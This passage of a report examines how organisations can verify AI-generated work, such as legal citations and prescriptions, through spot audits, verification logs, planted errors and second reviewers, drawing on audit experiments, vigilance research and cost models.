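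The company's safety protocol, which is binding under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), may contain stricter conditions. The agreement also provides for outside auditors vetted by the state. But the company and the state must both sign any amendment to the protocol, so tightening the review after bad results could be slow unless the protocol already allows for it.

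The early stages can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 500, the rule of three puts the rate of harm below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If the system harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 prescriptions include no such case. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A factory with a 1% defect limit would not relax inspection if only about 96% of items passed, but two doctors can disagree about an acne cream without either being wrong, so some of the disagreements may not be errors.

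An earlier Utah pilot lets a system from Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes 250 patients reviewed in real time and another 1,000 afterwards. Counting each drug class separately makes sense because a system might handle blood pressure pills well and antidepressants badly.

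Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals that its AI system recommended in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. These physicians were judging their own company's product, and the state has since started an independent review. Similarly, Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing Nolla's pilot.

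A 10% sample also leaves out, on average, 90% of the errors. If the system wrongly renews 20 prescriptions, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, so physicians would probably learn that something was wrong. But they would see only about two of the 20, and those two patients might already have taken the drug. An auditor who finds an error should therefore search the unsampled work for others with the same cause, such as those involving the same drug, prompt or lawyer. Where a single error could do permanent harm, somebody has to check the work before release.

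### When the auditor or the model changes

A firm that compares this year's audit with last year's assumes the auditor applied the same standard both times. This can be hard to verify, as the PCAOB's recent inspection results show. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. It puts the odds that chance produced the latest fall at 1 in 14,000.

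That calculation rules out luck, but it doesn't rule out more lenient inspections. The firms' audits may have improved, as they had the year before. But the Securities and Exchange Commission had also replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget, and firms can challenge draft findings before publication. The post presents leniency as the more likely explanation but labels this speculation. A different mix of random and risk-based selections could also have changed the figure.

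A law firm can test its own auditor more easily by adding ten of last year's audited briefs to this year's sample, without the earlier findings. If the auditor now finds only half of the faults recorded last year, a fall in the overall fault rate may reflect less thorough auditing rather than better briefs.

The AI model can change too, so clean results from an old version don't justify checking less of a new version's work. ISO 2859 allows reduced inspection only while production is steady, but AI companies release new versions every few months, and a version that is better overall may still be worse at a particular task.

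Suppose the law firm spreads 59 audits over the year, about five a month, and a model update raises the share of faulty briefs from 1% to 10%. The auditor needs 29 briefs from after the update to have a 95% chance of drawing a faulty one. At five a month that takes almost six months, during which the firm files about 480 briefs, 48 of them faulty. If the auditor instead reads the first 29 briefs written with the new version, the firm will probably find out within two weeks. The auditor can identify those briefs only if lawyers record in the log which model and version they used.

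## Whether audits and planted errors keep reviewers checking

A spot audit measures how often people skip checks, but it may also make them skip fewer checks. The most careful tests of this idea were done outside the office, with pollution auditors, road builders and local officials.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that this system worked badly. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never taken. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate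 for this, but it barely looked at the reports because it thought they were so unreliable.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 of the 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to fall under the audit rule. The researchers assigned each chosen plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Everybody knew the percentage but not which readings would be checked. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

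Near the end, the researchers also re-checked some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the true readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported almost 85%, so 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The auditors often reported narrow passes. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. A narrow pass is easy to invent and unlikely to attract attention, and much the same is true of an "OK" in a verification log.

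Auditors working under the new terms were 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new terms at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because they faced the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than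 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new terms as one package, so the experiment doesn't show what the re-checks would have achieved alone. Two non-randomised comparisons offer hints. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Auditors who had recently had a re-check also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected re-checks.

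*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report by the same team, describes a second experiment, which doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this is because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

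### Roads, town halls and tax returns

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with public money. A village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. After the money was awarded but before building began, Olken's field staff told 283 of the villages that they would certainly be audited, and the government's audit agency later confirmed this by letter. Olken chose these villages by randomly selecting subdistricts and including all of the study's villages in each one. When the roads were finished, his engineers dug into them to measure the rock, sand and gravel, and his team surveyed local prices and wages. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in the villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, and the share was about eight percentage points lower where an audit was certain.

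The engineers took these measurements before the final audits, so the threat of an audit seems to have worked on its own. But almost 20% of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts or skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were unusual, and the main punishment was having the findings read out at a village meeting. The threat worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years.

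In *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Litschig and Zamboni (2011) compared several kinds of misconduct in Brazil under the same audit threat. In May 2009 the federal audit agency drew 120 municipalities in a public lottery and wrote to their mayors that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their annual risk of an audit from about 5% to 25%. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of audited money involved fell by about 10 points.

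Health services did not measurably improve. Patients still reported that doctors were absent and that clinics were closed during opening hours. Litschig and Zamboni point out that officials have to document every step of a purchase and can go to prison for rigging one. A health worker accused of staying at home can dispute the patients' account, and at worst will lose their job.

An auditor can prove that a citation is hallucinated by searching a database for half a minute. Like a rigged purchase, it leaves evidence that can be checked. It is harder to prove afterwards whether a lawyer read a judgment carefully, just as it is harder to prove whether a doctor was at work. Audits will therefore tend to improve citation checks more than careful reading, unless the log contains marked passages and findings that an auditor can test.

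The largest of these experiments dealt with income tax. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them but not the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. In the working-paper version, Kleven and colleagues (2010) report that people declared more income after receiving a letter, especially one that stated a higher probability of an audit, and also after being audited the year before.

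The Danish audits also found that evasion varied with who reported the income. According to the study's published abstract, evasion was 0.3% for income that somebody else also reported to the tax authority, such as wages, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the country's low overall evasion more to this outside reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. A verification log is also self-reported, while a legal database's access record comes from an outsider. A firm that obtains both can compare them for every brief and have its auditors check only what the access record can't show.

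### What makes an audit worth fearing

The chance of discovery in the inequality for box-ticking is the reviewer's own estimate, so an audit that reviewers don't know about does not deter them. A firm could announce that it re-checks one brief in five, chosen at random. A lawyer who skips the check on ten briefs would then have an 89% chance of having at least one of them audited. If the firm re-checked one brief in 20, the chance would be 40%.

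People also learn the risk from experience. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, another study of Brazil's random audits, found that past audits also reduced corruption in neighbouring municipalities with local media, where people were likely to hear the results. Circulating anonymised audit findings inside a firm could have a similar effect at almost no cost.

The timing of an audit matters when people can fix or hide problems before the auditor arrives. Plants in Gujarat knew when their regular auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but the re-checks were unannounced. Villages in Olken's study knew about their audits in advance, but the audits still worked because every village on the list would get one and missing rock is hard to add to a finished road. A law firm can announce the audit rate in advance but draw the briefs for audit only after lawyers have filed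 them and the logs have closed, when it is too late to change them.

Someone outside the group being audited should choose the auditor, and a second auditor should occasionally repeat the work. If a partner picks a friendly colleague to audit his group's briefs, the firm has the same problem as Gujarat's old system, in which a reputation for leniency brought auditors business. Pay also affects what auditors report. Gujarat's bonus rewarded readings that matched the re-check, whereas paying for each fault would give auditors a reason to report trivial ones.

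Finally, somebody has to act on the audit result, though the consequence need not be severe. A lawyer with a bad audit might have to go through the next three logs with a supervisor, which is unpleasant enough to avoid but mild enough that the firm will impose it.

### Cheating where the auditor doesn't look

In the audited villages in Olken's study, less money went missing, but relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road (the average household's chance was 30%). The auditors checked receipts and gravel but not family ties. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard, but Olken found no similar increase for workers with many other social connections, so he leans towards favouritism as the explanation.

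Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, found a clearer case of displacement in the Philippines. A customs reform cracked down on one way of avoiding import duties, but only for shipments from certain countries. For those shipments, importers used that method less and instead sent goods through duty-free export zones. Yang could not rule out that total avoidance stayed the same.

Audits do not always displace waste, and two papers on Brazil's audits by Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier suggest opposite effects. *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption* found that audited municipalities employed more people in water provision and ran it less efficiently. *Audits and Government Hiring Practices* (2022) found that audited municipalities needed fewer employees for a given level of public services and hired more on merit. Perhaps officials who expect an audit sometimes clean up generally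 and sometimes just move the waste elsewhere.

An audit can also displace honest checking. In Olken's experiment, some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption* and found that encouraging villagers to take part reduced missing money only in villages without an audit. Lawyers who used to glance over a colleague's brief as a favour may likewise stop once the firm has an auditor.

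Displacement could take several forms in AI review. If the auditor tests only citations, lawyers may stop checking dates and figures. If the firm audits only briefs that lawyers declare as AI-assisted, some will stop declaring them. A firm can limit this by drawing the audit sample from all its briefs and having the auditor make one extra, unannounced check each month, such as whether the statement of facts matches the evidence.

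### When reviewers look and still miss

Audits deter people from skipping checks, but they do little to help a reviewer who reads every page and still overlooks a fault. One reason reviewers miss faults is that people get worse at finding things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

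When "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they say otherwise. They also miss some targets because they answer too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people correct their previous answer, and most of the increase in misses disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed many rare targets in harder, more realistic images, even when they could correct their answers. It is therefore sensible to let reviewers reopen a finished log entry, but that won't be enough to stop them from missing rare errors.

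The effect also occurs among experts. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

As AI errors become rarer, reviewers will probably find a smaller share of them. The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to 1,000 citations.

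| Citations with an error | Share of errors missed | Errors present | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The better AI model still leaves the fewest errors after review. Reviewers miss a larger share of its errors, but it makes so few that only three remain, compared with 35 or 16. The review itself becomes less valuable, since it removes seven errors instead of 84 for the same amount of reading. These figures also depend on the remaining errors being as easy to see as the old ones. If a better model mostly stops inventing cases but still misreads them, reviewers could easily miss six or seven errors instead of three.

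These experiments used images, and reviewing a brief is different. A reviewer who looks up a nonexistent case will get no result, however rare such cases are. The low-prevalence effect is a greater danger when the reviewer reads a judgment and has to decide when to stop.

Experiments with AI output suggest that people miss many errors even when errors are fairly common. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained a planted error. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors on average and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

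Qazi, Ali and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). Half of the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who got sound advice, although both groups had taken a 20-hour course on using AI.

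Neither experiment tested what happens when errors become rare. The nearest evidence is *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters recommendations from AI whose quality varied between recruiters. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and followed it more blindly.

### Planted errors

A planted error is a fault that somebody puts into the work on purpose to see whether reviewers find it. Airports test baggage screeners this way. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message appears saying that the image was a test and whether the screener caught it. The gun, knife or bomb isn't really in the bag, so a missed test endangers nobody.

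Companies that pay people to label data, such as by marking pedestrians in street photographs, mix in pictures for which they already have the right labels and drop workers who get too many wrong. These known-answer items stop being useful once workers recognise them. In *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that workers can identify the test items by pooling what they have seen, because the same items recur.

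Planted errors could help AI review by making errors less rare and by showing how many a reviewer finds. To raise the share of faulty citations from 1% to 10%, a firm would have to add about ten faulty ones to every 100, or four per brief. Practice before the review would take less work. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, a 2007 follow-up by Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert during the long stretches with few targets that followed. A lawyer could spend ten minutes on a practice page full of AI errors before starting on the real brief. The practice page is never part of a filing, so nobody has to remove its errors afterwards.

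The measurement is simple. Software engineers have used it since the 1970s under the name error seeding. If a reviewer finds *k* of *K* planted errors and also finds *n* real ones, then

estimated number of real errors = *n* × *K* / *k*

A reviewer who finds 14 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of about 70%. If the same reviewer finds seven real errors, there were probably ten, and three remain. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If a firm plants only citations to nonexistent cases, its lawyers may find 95% of them but miss half of the misused sources.

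Planted errors also help to distinguish reviewers who only tick the box from those who check but miss something. If a brief contains three planted errors, a lawyer who skips the check will find none, while a lawyer who checks properly and finds 70% of errors would miss all three less than 3% of the time. If the three are a nonexistent case, an altered quotation and a misused source, the result also shows what the lawyer checked. Rob Wilder, who looked up his cases but not his quotations in *Doe*, would have found the nonexistent case but missed the altered quotation.

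### A safe procedure

The obvious danger of planting errors is that one stays in the finished work. In January 2010, Slovak police hid real explosives in a traveller's luggage to test a sniffer dog. An officer failed to remove one sample, and the traveller unknowingly flew to Dublin with it. Irish police arrested him days later. A law firm that planted a false citation to test its reviewers could similarly file it by mistake, and would struggle to explain it to the judge.

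The airport method is safer because the false threat exists only on the screen. A firm can copy this by never putting a planted error into the document it will file:

1. The firm tells reviewers that it plants errors, roughly how often, and what it does with the results. It doesn't tell them when.
2. An editor outside the case team locks away the clean draft and makes a test copy. Planted errors go only into the copy.
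3. The editor models each error on one that an AI model has really made, and records its location, the original words and the planted words in a register that the reviewer can't open.
4. The document system blocks anyone from emailing the test copy outside the firm or filing it.
5. The reviewer checks the copy and completes the log as usual.
6. Once the reviewer has signed, the editor reveals every planted error, found or missed. The reviewer then checks the original wording in those places, which nobody has reviewed yet.
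7. The editor transfers the reviewer's genuine corrections to the clean draft and deletes the test copy.
8. Before release, software lists every difference between the final version and the clean draft. A second person confirms that each one is a genuine correction, and searches for the planted words in the register.

Step 6 is easy to forget. If the editor replaced a real quotation with a false one, the reviewer has checked only the false one, and the real quotation might also contain an error.

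The firm should skip the test when a deadline is close, because editors are most likely to mix up the two versions when rushed. The test also works only if the reviewer hasn't seen the draft before. A lawyer who prompted the AI may remember the original text, so the software would have to plant the error before showing the lawyer the output. For work that takes effect immediately, such as a prescription, practice cases are safer than live ones.

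### Trust and wasted effort

Some reviewers will see planted errors as a trap, especially if nobody warned them. In 2021 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system, learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed code to see whether it would pass review. The researchers said they had stopped the flawed changes before anyone adopted them. The maintainers, who had never agreed to take part, were furious, and a leading maintainer banned the university from contributing.

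Warning reviewers about the planted errors avoids the worst of this and has little downside, since baggage screeners also know about the false threats. It also helps if partners take the same tests as junior lawyers, and if a first miss leads to feedback rather than a mark in a personnel file. Individual feedback kept people working in the experiments on pairs, and planted errors give a firm specific errors to discuss. Lawyers who take pride in their work may still resent the tests. A firm that has just promised not to punish honest error also shouldn't dismiss somebody for missing two planted quotations.

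The other complaint is that skilled people waste time finding errors the firm planted. Adding four citations to a brief of 40 adds about 20 minutes of checking, or a tenth more work. Reviewers may also hunt for the planted error and relax once they find it, so the number should vary and often be zero. People who expect more errors also raise more false alarms. The firm should therefore count how often reviewers challenge sound citations, or it may credit reviewers with skill when they are only challenging more citations.

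Feedback on planted faults doesn't always teach much, either. Companies send their own staff fake phishing emails, which imitate messages from criminals trying to steal passwords, and offer training to those who fall for them. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation for eight months. Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. Reading email is a poor model for reviewing a brief, because people don't read their email in order to find fakes. But the result is a good reason to test planted errors before paying for them. A firm could plant errors in the briefs of half its practice groups, chosen at random, and then run the same spot audit on both halves.

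## What each design costs for the errors it stops

Checking costs money, and so do the errors that get through. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out how a factory should balance these costs when it buys components. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his all-or-none rule, which comes from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one item, *k*₂ the cost of letting a bad item through, and *p* the share of items that are bad. Inspecting an item costs *k*₁, and skipping it costs *p* × *k*₂ on average, so the factory should inspect everything if

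*p* > *k*₁ / *k*₂

and nothing if *p* is lower. Inspecting only some of the items costs something in between, so it is never the cheapest choice.

One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit, at 30 cents each. Repairing a finished set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1 circuit in 100 was bad. Only 15 in 100,000 were. With 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. Another example is a department store that could check a transaction for 25 cents or correct a mistake later for $500, so checking would pay if more than 1 transaction in 2,000 was wrong. The actual rate was 1 in 1,000, so checking them all was the cheaper policy.

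In the imaginary law firm, a check costs $25. If each hallucinated citation filed costs the firm $10,000, the threshold for checking is 1 hallucination in 400 citations. Suppose AI tools hallucinate 200 of the 40,000 citations in the firm's drafts each year, or 1 in 200. Filing all 200 would cost $2 million, while checking all 40,000 would cost $1 million, so the firm should check every citation.

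The $10,000 is an assumption. It equals the sanction in California's first published appellate opinion on AI hallucinations in a brief, according to NexLaw (2026), a legal AI company. The average cost could be lower, because a fine usually covers a whole brief and many bad citations go unnoticed. Lost clients and rework could make it higher. Deming's factories had firmer figures because they tested every finished product, which exposed any bad component.

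### Imperfect checks and unstable error rates

Deming's rule assumes that an inspection always finds the fault. If a reviewer finds only a share *d* of the errors, a check is worth less, and the condition becomes

*p* > *k*₁ / (*d* × *k*₂)

A check that catches 90% of errors moves the firm's threshold only slightly, to 1 in 360, but one that catches 30% moves it to 1 in 120. The firm's error rate of 1 in 200 citations is below that second threshold, so it should not pay for the 30% check and would do better to spend the money on a better way of checking.

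The rule also requires a stable error rate. SPC for Excel warns that a factory that stops inspecting must still sample enough to know that the supplier's quality is steady. AI models' error rates often aren't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting prompts. Early models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The share fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. OpenAI has since replaced all these models, but a firm can't assume that every upgrade reduces errors.

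An average can also combine two very different error rates. Suppose half of the firm's citations come from a research tool that invents 1 in 1,000, and the other half from a chatbot that invents 9 in 1,000. The average is still 1 in 200, but the firm should check only the chatbot's half. If the checks catch every error, this costs $500,000 for the checks and $200,000 for the 20 errors in the research tool's half, compared with $1 million for checking everything.

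The firm needs evidence that the error rate in a group of citations is below the threshold before it stops checking that group. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the rule of three to this decision. For a threshold of 1 in 400, the firm would need to check about 1,200 citations and find no errors, which means 30 briefs and 100 hours of work. Even 1,200 is an optimistic figure because hallucinated citations come in clusters, and the firm has to start again when it changes models.

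Deming's inspector either tests a component or doesn't, but a lawyer also decides how long to read. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault rises quickly at first and then levels off. Let *κ* be the average time it takes to find a fault that is there, *R* the time to repair it, and *c* the time it costs somebody later if it escapes. If reviewers know the true error rate and stop reading at the best moment, then

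share of drafts that go out with a fault = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If a fault takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to clean up later, this share is about 0.85%. The formula does not include the AI's own error rate. A better model therefore speeds up the work without improving its quality, because the reviewer sensibly spends less time on each draft. Quality improves only when the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer should stop checking.

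Misjudging the AI's error rate wastes time, especially when the reviewer underestimates it. In the same example, a reviewer who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33 minutes overall after counting the time lost to missed errors. (This assumes that errors are common enough for the reviewer still to do some checking.) A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes.

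Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts containing nine figures from company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes of work and each escaped error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. When Lijo gave the true error rate, the model looked up either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews, much as Deming's rule recommends. In another test, 30% of the drafts were faulty but Lijo told the model the rate was 3%. The model usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave, but a lawyer who believes a vendor's accuracy claims has the same reason to skip the checks.

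### The four designs compared

Checking every citation once takes the law firm 3,333 hours a year. A verification log adds 667 hours if each entry takes a minute. A full second check adds 3,333 hours. An auditor who re-checks every citation in 59 briefs needs 197 hours.

To compare how many errors each design stops for these hours, the firm has to guess the effect sizes, since nobody seems to have measured them for AI output. The table below assumes that there are 200 hallucinated citations a year and that lawyers detect 90% of those they actually check. It also assumes that they actually check 70% under a bare sign-off, so 200 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.9), or 74, go undetected. The other assumptions are that a log raises the share actually checked to 90%, that audits raise it to 85%, and that a second reviewer leaves it at 70% but catches 60% of the remaining errors.

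| | Citations really checked | Errors that escape | Extra hours | Further errors stopped | Hours per further error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sign-off | 70% | 74 | – | – | – |
| Verification log | 90% | 38 | 1,333 | 36 | 37 |
| Spot audits | 85% | 47 | 697 | 27 | 26 |
| Four-eyes review | 70% | 30 | 3,333 | 44 | 75 |

The extra hours include the additional checking that each design prompts. With a log, for instance, lawyers spend 667 hours writing entries and another 667 reading sources they would otherwise have skipped. A managing partner might object that the firm was already paying for that reading and is only now getting it. If the additional checking is not counted, stopping each further error takes 19 hours with a log and seven with audits, but still 75 with a second reviewer.

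Each further error stopped costs about $7,700 with audits, $11,100 with a log and $22,500 with a second reviewer, at $300 an hour and including the extra reading. If an escaped error costs $10,000, only the audits pay for themselves. With a second reviewer on every brief, the firm's total cost for checking and escaped errors is about $2 million, the same as with no checking. Under Deming's rule, a second check that finds 60% of errors pays for itself only if more than 1 citation in 240 is bad, and after the first check only about 1 in 540 still is.

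The $10,000 figure therefore matters a great deal, because the cheapest design changes as errors become more expensive. This assumes that only one design is used at a time and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Cost of one escaped error | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Under $5,600 | No checking |
| $5,600 to $7,700 | Bare sign-off |
| $7,700 to $21,200 | Spot audits |
| $21,200 to $71,400 | Verification log |
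| Over $71,400 | Four-eyes review |

A marketing department and a law firm could therefore look at the same evidence and reasonably choose different designs.

The ranking also depends on whether reviewers skip the check or do it and miss the error, since logs and audits mainly prevent skipping. The next table shows the hours needed to stop each additional error under different assumptions.

| Change in the assumptions | Log | Audits | Second reviewer |
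|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 26 | 75 |
| Second reviewer catches only a third of the remaining errors | 37 | 26 | 135 |
| Log and audits raise true checking by only two points | 204 | 73 | 75 |
| Each reviewer finds 30% of errors in what they check | 111 | 77 | 70 |
| Same, and the first reviewer already checks everything | Stops none | Stops none | 79 |

The second row uses roughly the share of errors that the second nurse caught in the Sydney simulation. In the third row, where lawyers mostly tick the boxes, the log takes far too many hours for each error it stops, but audits remain competitive because they take so little time. In the last two rows, which are closer to the case of misused sources, a second reviewer takes the fewest hours per error stopped, although none of the designs would recover its cost if each error cost $10,000. Doubling the number of errors would halve the hours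 in every row without changing the ranking.

The 30% may be too pessimistic. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked AI models whether each source supported its claim. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations that Verma had switched to an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number in citations from court opinions, the models caught 37% to 61%. Three legal analysts who judged small samples agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time. But the analysts were looking for faults and knew that some citations were wrong. A lawyer who is checking the fortieth citation in a brief and expects no error will probably do worse.

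### How long people take to check AI output

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a set of tasks from real occupations, provides the broadest measurements of checking time. For 220 of these tasks, professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do the work, and expert graders took 109 minutes to assess an AI's version. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but only 1.12 times as fast after counting the time to review its work and redo any task on which it did worse than the professionals. Lijo calculates that even if all of GPT-5's work were acceptable, this process could be at most 3.6 times as fast as doing the work by hand, because review alone takes 27% as long. A lawyer checking a brief for release might need more or less time than a grader.

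Programmers seem to spend a similar share of their time on checking. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which 21 programmers labelled recordings of their own work. They had spent 22.4% of the recorded time thinking about and verifying an AI assistant's suggestions.

Office workers report higher figures in surveys. Employees in a 3,200-person survey by the software company Workday spent about 37% of the time AI saved them correcting and rewriting its output, according to Quartz. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes a survey in which workers said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and trying again. Executives surveyed by the software company Foxit spent four hours and 20 minutes a week validating AI output,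 which left them a net saving of only 16 minutes, TechRadar reports. These answers rely on people's memories and mix checking with rewriting, so they are a poor guide to how long a careful check should take.

Two experiments are more directly relevant to verification logs because they timed people who were given the source passages. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from short science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People with the full article took 45.8 seconds per answer, and those with three relevant passages took 33.0 seconds without a significant loss of accuracy. A third group, which got an AI-written explanation instead, took 25.4 seconds but accepted 86.5% of the answers and missed more of the wrong ones.

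In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against a list of legal requirements. Half the students saw AI recommendations with quotations from the case files. These students took 25.9% less time per requirement than the others and were 6.0% more accurate. They sometimes followed wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

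These savings of about a quarter are much smaller than the one in the earlier example, where a marked passage cut a re-check from five minutes to one. A marked passage probably saves more time in a long judgment than in a short article, but a firm should time a few re-checks before it budgets one minute for each. The results also support logging the source's own words rather than an AI explanation, since the explanations made people faster partly by making them less critical.

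### Costs outside the timesheet

A second reviewer delays the brief as well as spending hours on it. The check itself takes three hours and 20 minutes, but the brief may first have to wait behind others. In the simplest model of a queue, where work arrives at random and each job varies in length, the average wait is

time per job × *b* / (1 − *b*)

where *b* is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. If the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, a brief waits about 13 working hours. At 95%, it waits 63 hours, or roughly eight working days. Only 19% more briefs would be enough to cause that change. Writing a log adds 40 minutes to each brief, and an audit after filing adds no delay at all.

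The number of briefs may well grow, since AI makes drafting much faster. In science, according to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a model can also produce an analysis in moments, but a researcher may have to reproduce the result or consult another expert to check it. Better models can help with checking but can also take researchers into fields they don't know well. Jarmak (2026) reports in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that reviewers were already scarce in large software organisations before AI agents began proposing changes. Each document can also take longer to check. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each legal document and drew them from less famous cases.

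When the work piles up, reviewers may check less instead of letting the queue grow. The Los Angeles court that supplied the cases for Worledge and colleagues receives up to 30,000 requests a year for judgment against people who have not responded to a debt claim. Its attorneys have about four minutes per request to verify over a dozen requirements. The research assistants who re-checked 188 cases took about 14 minutes per case and found that the court should have rejected at least 4% of the requests it had granted and reduced the award in another 10%. If the same attorneys had to check every request twice, they would have about two minutes per check.

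Adding a second reviewer can also make each reviewer feel less responsible. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, William Lunsford did not check the citations because Matthew Reeves had already reviewed the motion. If the law firm's first reviewers check 60% of citations instead of 70% because they know a colleague will check after them, 37 errors are missed instead of 30.

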